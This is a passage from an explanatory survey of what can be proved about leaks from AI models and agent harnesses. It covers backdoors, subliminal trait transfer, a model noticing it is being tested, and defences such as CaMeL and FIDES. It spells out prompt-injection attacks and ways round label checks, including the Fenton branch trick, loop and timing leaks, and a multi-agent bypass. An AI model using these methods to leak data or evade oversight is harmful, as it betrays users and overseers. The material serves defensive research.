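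Radio is much faster. In *AirHopper* (2014), members of the same group used a program on an isolated computer to make its display cable emit radio signals that a mobile phone's FM receiver could pick up. They measured transfer rates of 13 to 60 bytes per second at distances of 1 to 7 metres, enough to send the key in a few seconds.

These channels need a receiver nearby, so an operator can reduce the risk by keeping other equipment at a distance. That may not help if the operator is the one under suspicion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for an outside inspector to monitor all data entering or leaving a data centre that runs AI models. The design assumes that all communication passes through one monitored device, and the paper acknowledges that radio, power lines and heat could carry data past it. Since the operator controls the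 building, it could install both the sender and the receiver.

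## Trained models: what can be proved about what they reveal

An inspector who could see every signal entering and leaving a data centre would still not know what its AI models might reveal. A kernel such as seL4 consists of instructions that somebody wrote for a reason. The code that runs a large language model can fit in a few hundred lines, most of which multiply and add numbers. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that a training program adjusted in small steps until the outputs resembled the training data. The same code can run any set of parameters, so a proof about the code proves almost nothing about what a particular model will output.

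A trained model also has no specification. The seL4 proof compares the kernel with a description of everything it may do, but nobody has written down the right answer to every prompt. Noninterference asks for less, because it only compares what Low observes in two runs. Someone still has to decide which secret should make no difference, and a trained model has three kinds:

| Secret | Example of a leak | What must not affect the output |
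|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model repeats a private letter from its training data | Whether the letter was in the data |
| Current input | An assistant with a confidential file in its prompt quotes it to an outsider | The contents of the file |
| Parameters | A customer reconstructs a company's model from its answers | The values of the parameters |

Nobody can meet the last requirement in full, because a model whose outputs do not depend on its parameters is useless. The simplest kind of network multiplies each of *d* inputs by its own parameter and adds the results to one further parameter. A customer needs only *d* + 1 exact answers to work out all the parameters. Setting every input to 0 reveals the added parameter, and setting one input at a time to 1 reveals the rest. Larger networks are harder to reconstruct, but their answers still carry information about their parameters.

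### Verifying a network

For the current input, noninterference is easy to state. Let *f* be the network, *h* the secret part of its input and *l* the public part. The network leaks nothing about *h* if, for every *l* and every pair of secrets *h* and *h′*:

*f(h, l) = f(h′, l)*

A verifier can check this by self-composition, using two copies of the network.

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose *h* lies between −1 and 1 and a small network outputs:

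*ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) − h*

A quick analysis bounds each term separately. The two ReLUs each give a number between 0 and 1, and the last term lies between −1 and 1, so the analysis can only place the output between −2 and 2, which doesn't rule out a leak. Treating the two signs of *h* separately shows that the output is always 0. If *h* is positive or zero, the output is *h* − 0 − *h* = 0, and if *h* is negative, it is 0 + *h* − *h* = 0. The network is therefore secure, and the apparent leak was a formal flow.

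Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers can usually avoid most of this work by computing rough limits first and splitting only where the limits are too loose. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple conditions on ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

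A short construction shows that leakage is just as hard to check. Take a logic puzzle with *k* clauses, such as "*a*, or not *b*, or *c*", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false. Deciding whether any choice of letters makes every clause true is a standard NP-complete problem. A ReLU can evaluate a clause. The one above has the value

*1 − ReLU(b − a − c)*

which is 0 when *a* and *c* are false and *b* is true, and 1 otherwise. Now build a network that takes the letters as public inputs and a bit *s* as the secret, adds up the values of the clauses, and outputs:

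*ReLU(s + number of true clauses − k)*

The network outputs *s* if every clause is true and 0 otherwise, so it leaks *s* exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Unlike the halting problem, whether it leaks is decidable, because a verifier could try every combination of letters, but the time needed can grow exponentially.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest in which 8 teams ran their verifiers on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Over the years, the contest's networks have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

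The larger figure gives too favourable an impression. A typical problem for an image classifier is to determine whether tiny changes to one picture can alter the answer. Noninterference for a language model has to hold for every secret and every public input, and there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The leading language models also have far more parameters than VGG16.

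An assistant that summarises a confidential file for its owner is useful only because its output depends on the file. Even with a faster verifier, its developer would therefore have to state which dependence is acceptable. Programmers do this with declassification, by marking the line of code that releases the information, but a trained model has no such line.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer can test a model thoroughly and study its parameters and still miss a backdoor, however clever the tests are. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company returns an accurate one that contains a backdoor. Anyone with the company's secret key can turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few details of an application,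 such as the last digits of the loan amount.

This backdoor changes a decision rather than leaking a secret, but a Trojan could work the same way. A network could behave correctly until it receives a trigger, then output confidential data from its prompt.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The company treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. It adds a signature checker to the classifier, and the checker overrides the classifier's output whenever the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature. If each application had room for a 128-bit signature and only one value were valid, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

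Cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function, so this construction works for every classifier if one-way functions exist, which is also the assumption behind undetectable steganography. Even someone who has the parameters can't feasibly find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. But that person might notice the signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it.

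Their second construction hides the backdoor from someone who sees everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

*output = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))*

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random and then trains only the weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure, except that each *gᵢ* comes from a rigged distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector to the input *x* shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, so the classifier reverses its answer. Telling the rigged numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

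The theorems cover the following settings:

| Classifier | What the inspector may examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer of cosines with random weights | Everything | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights | Everything | Finding a faint pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

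The models in the last two rows are very different from a modern language model, which has many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive further training. The backdoor is also easy to copy. Its trigger is the same secret vector every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any input. Seeing examples of the signature backdoor doesn't help anyone trigger it on new inputs.

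The backdoor relies on the hardness of problems about arbitrary lattices, so a weakness recently found in structured lattices does not directly affect it. *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (Free Press Journal, December 2026) reports that Claude models found a quantum algorithm that, for extremely large keys, beats earlier attacks on the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

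These theorems limit only efficient tests. An exhaustive search could expose a backdoor, but it would take far too long. The theorems also limit certification. An efficient inspection that approves honestly trained cosine networks must approve backdoored ones almost as often, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. The inspector could avoid approving backdoored networks only by rejecting honest ones too, or by checking how the network was made.

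### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss checking the training as one remedy. A company can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. This is not enough for the cosine network, because the dishonest trainer does run the agreed program and cheats only in the random numbers. The client therefore has to supply those numbers or get them from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proof takes the company considerably more work than the training alone. The method also assumes that the client knows which program to ask for, and a client who is paying for expertise may not.

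The client could instead train the finished network a little more in the hope of disrupting the backdoor, but this may have no effect. Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures how the error changes when each parameter changes slightly on its own, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that changing any single parameter makes no difference to the output. Every measured change in the error is then zero, so further training leaves the network unchanged.

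Smoothing is more promising. The client runs the classifier on several slightly altered copies of an input and averages the answers. A backdoor that depends on the exact last digits of a loan amount stops working, because most of the copies have other digits. The client does not need to know whether a backdoor exists. But smoothing protects only against triggers much smaller than the alterations, and larger alterations make the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows how large the alterations will be can design a trigger that survives them.

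Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan went further in 2025 with *Oblivious defense in ML models*, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites. They use known regularities in the correct answers. The simplest case is a quantity *f* that is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, so that for any *r*:

*f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)*

To get the answer for *x*, the client picks *r* at random, asks the model about *x + r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives *x*, so a trigger in *x* has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, whatever the attacker put in *x*. The defence relies on what the client knows about the correct answers, not on the model, which the attacker may have designed. It works only for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable regularity, and nobody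 knows a comparable formula for tasks such as replying to a letter.

### Differential privacy

There is a stronger guarantee for training data. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers. Some of these passages each appeared in only one training document. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one record can affect the result of training.

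Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ in one record. A training program satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

*P(result of training on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result of training on D′ is in S)*

The program must make random choices for this to be useful. If ε is 0, the two probabilities are always equal, so the result reveals nothing about the record. This is noninterference for one record, and a larger ε relaxes it by a known amount.

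For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the training data includes Ann's medical record. An adversary who knows every other record examines the finished model and guesses how the coin fell. Beforehand, the odds are 1 to 1. With ε = 1, no result can be more than *e*, or about 2.72, times as likely with the record as without it. The odds therefore rise to at most 2.72 to 1, and the adversary is right with a probability of at most:

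*2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 73%*

In Smith's measure of guessing, that is a leak of at most 0.55 bits. The limit allows for an adversary with unlimited computing power, any number of questions to the model and a full copy of its parameters. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Highest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

A training program usually achieves this by calculating the parameter change from each record, shrinking any change above a fixed size, and adding random noise to the total. No record can then move the parameters far compared with the noise. The proof is about this short program and holds for any data and any network, so nobody has to analyse the billions of parameters it produces. In practice, the guarantee usually also allows a very small probability of failure.

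The noise makes the model less accurate, and the protection depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in 2025, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its ε is at most 2, so an adversary can be right at most about 88% of the time in the coin-toss test. This limit does not hold for a fact that appears in many sequences.

If a secret appears in *k* records, the guarantee for it weakens to *k* × ε. With ε = 1 and ten copies of Ann's record, the adversary's limit rises to 99.995%, which is no real protection. Company secrets often appear in many documents, and family secrets in many people's messages. Differential privacy also lets a model learn general patterns. If the data show that people in Ann's job usually earn a certain salary, the model can reveal roughly what Ann earns even if her record was never in the data.

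The guarantee does not apply to the prompt, so a model trained with perfect privacy can still repeat a confidential file that someone gives it later. The theorem is about the training program, so the guarantee also depends on that program having run correctly with properly random noise. It may not be possible to tell from the finished parameters whether it did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

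Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They may filter those outputs first to remove anything unwanted. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They call this subliminal learning. Unlike steganography, it happens without anyone trying to hide a message.

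In the main experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed the 23% to 38% of answers that were not in the right format. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Preferences shifted in the same way for all ten animals and trees in the experiment. Training on numbers from a model with no special instructions had no comparable effect.

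Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way to make a teacher, then collected lists of numbers from it, leaving out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

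A more realistic version used the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems. The student still gave such answers about 8% of the time, even though a filter had removed wrong answers and anything that looked suspicious, which together made up 56% of the teacher's output.

Several results suggest that the filters did not miss subtle references to owls or violence. The lists contain only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. A language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the lists in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect. The trait generally passed only between copies of the same model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began training from the same parameters.

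Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. A toy network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, illustrates the idea. Both parameters start at 0, and the network outputs *ax + by* for an input (*x*, *y*). The input (1, 1) stands for a question about owls, and (1, 0) stands for a request for numbers.

1. Training on the owl question raises the teacher's *a* and *b* to 0.1 each.
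2. The teacher's answer to the number request is now 0.1, where it used to be 0.
3. The student starts from the same parameters and learns to imitate that one answer, which raises its *a* to 0.1.
4. The student's answer to the owl question is now 0.1 as well, although it has never seen that question.

The general argument is similar. Let *T* be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let *∇f(x)* describe how the output for input *x* responds to each parameter. The teacher's answer to *x* has then moved by about *∇f(x)·T*. A student that takes one small step to imitate these answers changes its own parameters by an amount *S* proportional to the average of *(∇f(x)·T) ∇f(x)*. Multiplying by *T* gives:

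*S·T ∝ average of (∇f(x)·T)² ≥ 0*

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. The student also improves at whatever task the teacher trained on, unless the product is zero. In the toy example, the product would be zero if the number request were (1, −1), because the teacher's answer to it would still be 0.

The theorem requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters and each to take a single, sufficiently small step. The student must also train on the teacher's full numerical outputs. If the starting points differ, the student mostly learns the answers the teacher would have given before acquiring the trait. The language-model experiments fall outside the theorem because they used many steps and filtered samples of text. Cloud and colleagues consider the exact conditions for transmission in practice an open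 question.

The effect was less consistent in two models with public parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, where preferences for some animals did not transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of adapting a model by training a small set of added parameters, and so questions how general it is. According to the paper, OpenAI does not give details of its training procedure, which makes the strongest results hard to examine. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, but it also does not show how large the effect will be in ordinary training.

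The experiments show that checking what data mean is not enough to prove that the data carry no secret. A three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits, so 10,000 lists have ample room for a trait. Differential privacy in the student's training would offer little protection, because the trait influences all 10,000 examples and the guarantee covers each example separately. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations should also track where models and data came from.

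### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network computes its outputs. An explanation of one mechanism can reveal a leak, but only a complete explanation could show that there is none, because a hidden behaviour could lie in whatever is left out. If the lattice assumption is true, no efficient method of interpretation can succeed in every case for the cosine networks with backdoors.

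Two leading groups have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into meaningful components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes.

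Some researchers are more hopeful. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Mowshowitz considers this an important result but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. The result would still not be enough to show that something is absent from a model. In a network with a million neurons, the other 10% would amount to 200,000 poles, and a pole with one main job may have smaller ones too.

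Anthropic has had more success in translating a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a language model together, one to describe a snapshot of the original model's activity in words and the other to rebuild the snapshot from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes identified a situation as a test without saying so. Other methods supported this finding.

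The training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being truthful. A description could therefore omit a secret that takes up very little of the activity and hardly affect the reconstruction. Lindsey nevertheless sees a growing need for monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may catch fewer problems.

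## Controls around a trained model: tracking labels and limiting output

If developers cannot prove what a trained model will reveal, they can assume it may reveal anything it has read and prove properties of the software around it instead. This works because a language model only produces text. When it acts as an agent, an ordinary program called a harness passes it the user's request, reads its replies and carries out the tool calls in them, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message. People wrote the harness line by line, so methods developed for kernels and compilers apply to it. The model corresponds to Lampson's borrowed program and the harness to the supervisor.

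### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a secrecy label to each piece of data, carries the labels through every computation, and blocks outputs whose labels forbid them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. One kind of label they use is the set of people who may read something. Suppose Ann asks her agent for a report on a project:

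1. Ann's request is public, so the conversation between the harness and the model starts with a label that lets anyone read it.
2. The model asks for a confidential email that Ann, Ben and Carla may read. The harness adds the email to the conversation, whose label becomes {Ann, Ben, Carla}.
3. The model asks for a budget that Ann, Ben and Dev may read. Only people who may read both documents may now read the conversation, so its label shrinks to {Ann, Ben}.
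4. The model asks to send a summary to Ben. He is on the label, so the harness sends it.
5. The model asks to send the summary to an address outside the company. That address is not on the label, so the harness refuses.

The harness decides without examining the summary. It gives the whole reply the label of the whole conversation, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's reply depend on which parts of its input. A paraphrase, a translation or a message hidden in the choice of wording therefore gets the same label as a word-for-word copy. The rule also blocks harmless messages. After the third step, for example, the agent can no longer write to Carla, even about the email she is allowed to read.

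Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. This helps defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, an email might tell the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to the attacker. If the harness labels such emails untrusted, it can refuse any important action the model proposes after reading one. The secrecy rule alone would not stop the model from following the email's instructions, but it would stop confidential text from reaching the attacker.

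### Hiding data from the model

These rules can leave an agent unable to do much after it has read one confidential or untrusted item. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, avoids this by keeping such items out of the conversation. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool. If a task requires reading the contents, the harness gives them to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the output in another variable. Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 and called it the dual-LLM pattern.

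Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. The table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
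| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks. Many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, so the checks hardly affected the ordinary agent there, and GPT-4o often handled FIDES's variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

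Against the ordinary agent without checks, 152 injections succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with label checks, after Costa and colleagues discounted three cases that they thought the benchmark had misjudged. This is good evidence about hijacking, but the benchmark includes no attempts by a model to leak secrets covertly. In these tests, FIDES also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The evidence about leaks therefore has to come from Costa and colleagues' proofs.

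They proved a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the sequence of operations the agent carried out in one run. If two sets of stored data, *d₁* and *d₂*, look the same to Low, then *g(d₁)* and *g(d₂)* must also look the same to Low. This rules out copying a secret into something Low can read. Noninterference is stricter because it also covers whether the agent would have carried out different operations if the secret had been different. Under explicit secrecy, someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the secret from the order of the calls.

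Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool that writes public data after using one that reads secrets. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

FIDES can make an exception for short answers. The harness can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, and a policy may release the answer because it carries little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, but this limit applies to each answer separately. If a policy didn't limit the number of answers, 256 of them could reveal a 256-bit key. Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their benchmark tests.

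### CaMeL and the plan written in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the data that tools return. It writes a short Python program to carry out the request, and a quarantined model reads documents for that program. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), examines the call and its arguments and returns "allow" or "deny".

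*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step that is not already in the program. The policies then restrict what data each step may send. CaMeL's creators did not prove a theorem about how completely the interpreter tracks information, and called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

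Because the policies are applied to one call at a time, several permitted calls can together reveal something. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, lists such combinations and side channels among CaMeL's limitations. It also notes that CaMeL assumes the request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%.

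Connecting several agents can break the guarantee even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the text as untrusted, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it followed the injected instruction and emailed the data to the attacker.

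The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Some tasks became harder to complete, though less so for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's secrecy policies for these experiments, so the results cover hijacked plans, not covert leaks.

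### A message that contains no secret

Labelling the text of messages is not enough, because the decision to send a message can also reveal a secret. Suppose an agent manages a bank account, and an attacker gets it to email them the word "rich" if the balance is above £10,000. The email contains no part of the balance, but whether it arrives tells the attacker whether the balance is above £10,000, which is one bit of information. Twenty such instructions, each halving the remaining range, would reveal any balance up to about a million pounds to the nearest pound.

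To stop this, the harness has to label the decision as well as the text, much as a security type system restricts code that depends on a secret condition. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL does this and blocks the email. They also found a way around it, using a trick that J. S. Fenton described in 1974:

1. Set two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true.
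2. If the balance is above £10,000, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send the email.

CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns something to it, which gives these two runs:

| Step | Balance above £10,000 | Balance £10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *tmp* becomes false, with a secret label | Skipped, so *tmp* stays true and public |
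| 3 | Skipped, so *rich* stays true and public | *rich* becomes false and stays public |
| 4 | The agent sends the email | The agent sends nothing |

In both runs *rich* has a public label, yet its value shows whether the balance is above £10,000. CaMeL therefore allows the email. The standard fix is to stop the program if it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. The program would then stop at the second step when the balance is high and continue when it is low. Stopping also reveals one bit, but most systems of this kind accept this leak because a program can stop only once per run.

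CaMeL could leak much more than one bit through whether a program stops. When its policies stop a program, an ordinary Python loop outside the label tracking can start another attempt. Each attempt can leak one more bit, so a program that keeps adapting can eventually send the whole secret.

Tallam and Miller describe some simpler leaks. A program can fetch a public web page *n* times, where *n* is the secret, so anyone who can read the website's log can learn the secret by counting the requests. It can also cause an error only when a secret has a certain value, or take longer for some secrets than for others. They suggest repairs such as capping the number of repetitions, combining repeated calls into one, and making every step take as long as its slowest case. They do not report testing these repairs against leaks.

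### A theorem that covers branches

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close the gaps they had found. Every value in an LLMbda program has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If the model's reply is a program, it runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. A program cannot add to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. But it can start a separate conversation, use it for confidential data and discard it, so programmers can build the dual-LLM pattern or choose a different design.

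Their main theorem is a form of noninterference, checked by the proof assistant Lean. It has to deal with probabilities, because a language model chooses its words at random, and with programs that never finish. Suppose Low can see a program answer "yes" or "no", and the probabilities depend on a secret bit:

| Outcome | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50% | 40% |
| "No" | 30% | 50% |
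| No answer, ever | 20% | 10% |

The test for the condition adds up the larger of the two probabilities for each answer. Here the sum is 50% + 50% = 100%. The condition allows any sum up to 100%, because the whole difference could come from runs that never finish. If a secret of 1 instead gave "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 60%, the sum would be 110%, which violates the condition.

Garby and colleagues also proved that the two distributions of answers can differ by no more than the average chance of getting no answer. In the table, both the difference and the limit are 15 percentage points. For a program that always finishes, the limit is zero, so the secret has no effect on the answers.

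The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, and does not assume that the model behaves well. It applies directly to the interpreter that people run, so there is no separate description that might differ from the code. It still depends on correct labels for data sources and correct checks in the tools that send data out. The theorem treats tools as part of the program and accounts for results and probabilities but not running times, so it does not cover timing channels.

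Some tasks require a program to act on untrusted data. LLMbda therefore lets a program relabel such data as trusted, in an explicit step that a reviewer can find. Garby and colleagues proved that this step cannot release secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker chooses. Relabeling can still let an attacker influence what the agent does.

They built an agent called Randori in the language and ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each with nine possible injections, repeating every case three times. These results are for GPT-5.2 and exclude some CaMeL attack runs that did not finish.

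| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

The evidence that Randori offers strong protection without CaMeL's loss of usefulness is weaker than it looks. The comparison used only 16 tasks, so the margins of error on the completion rates are about 19 to 27 percentage points. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and it can relabel untrusted data. In a test with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% when Garby and colleagues removed that ability. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and injection, the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never contain, so it would normally fail even without label checks.

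Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking labels cannot distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a false one in the same file. Without relabelling, Randori blocked the attack but could not carry out the genuine instruction either.

### Letting another model decide

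Somebody still has to decide which confidential information an agent may release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, which uses another language model for part of this decision. FLOWSEAL protects against outsiders who persuade an agent, without any prompt injection, to reveal its user's data.

In one of their attacks, an outsider makes a shared page that mixes true and invented statements about someone's health, and asks the agent to tidy it by removing the entries that do not match its records. The entries that remain are the true ones, so the agent reveals confidential information without writing any. With ten entries, the pattern of deletions can carry up to 10 bits. This attack revealed 75.6% of the confidential items when used against an agent with detailed written instructions to check identity and consent.

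FLOWSEAL tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It always allows sharing with recipients the data's owner has approved and always blocks sharing with those the owner has forbidden. For any other recipient, it gives the protected records and the proposed output to a separate model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the conversation, so an outsider cannot argue with it.

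The theorem is that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe". The proof therefore covers the interception, and the rest depends on how often the model makes mistakes. Shim and colleagues measured this for several attacks:

| Attack | Items leaked with written instructions only | Items leaked with FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
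| Asking the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asking it to delete false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between email and a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across all the attacks tested. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful alternative defence. But when the data's owner was willing to consent to a disclosure, FLOWSEAL completed it only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences, largely because the agent asked for consent less often.

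These results depend on the checking model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that allowed every message to an unknown recipient, the shared-page attack leaked 24.9% of items. With a rule that blocked every such message, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

These measurements also assume that the agent does not leak on purpose. A model could hide a record in the wording of a message that looked ordinary to the checker, and no efficient inspection can reliably detect well-made steganography. FIDES and LLMbda do not need to detect it, because their labels cover the whole reply.

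### Caps on outgoing data

Blocking confidential output does not help when a system has to keep sending text to outsiders. For example, a company that sells access to a language model keeps the model's parameters, or weights, on the servers that answer customers. An attacker who takes control of one of these servers can send the weights out in its answers. The company cannot stop sending answers, but it can limit how much data leaves.

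Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the rate at which data could leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Weights are large, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 megabit per second, sending it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The same cap gives almost no protection to a short secret:

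| Cap | One terabyte of weights | A one-megabyte document | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 8 seconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 2.2 hours | 0.26 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 254,000 years | 93 days | 4 minutes 16 seconds |

A busy service cannot run under any of these caps. If its servers send customers a terabyte of text a day, they need an average of 93 megabits per second, and a thief who could use the whole connection could steal a terabyte of weights in a day. A lower cap would mean turning customers away. The alternative is to reduce how much hidden information each answer can carry.

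### Recomputing the answer

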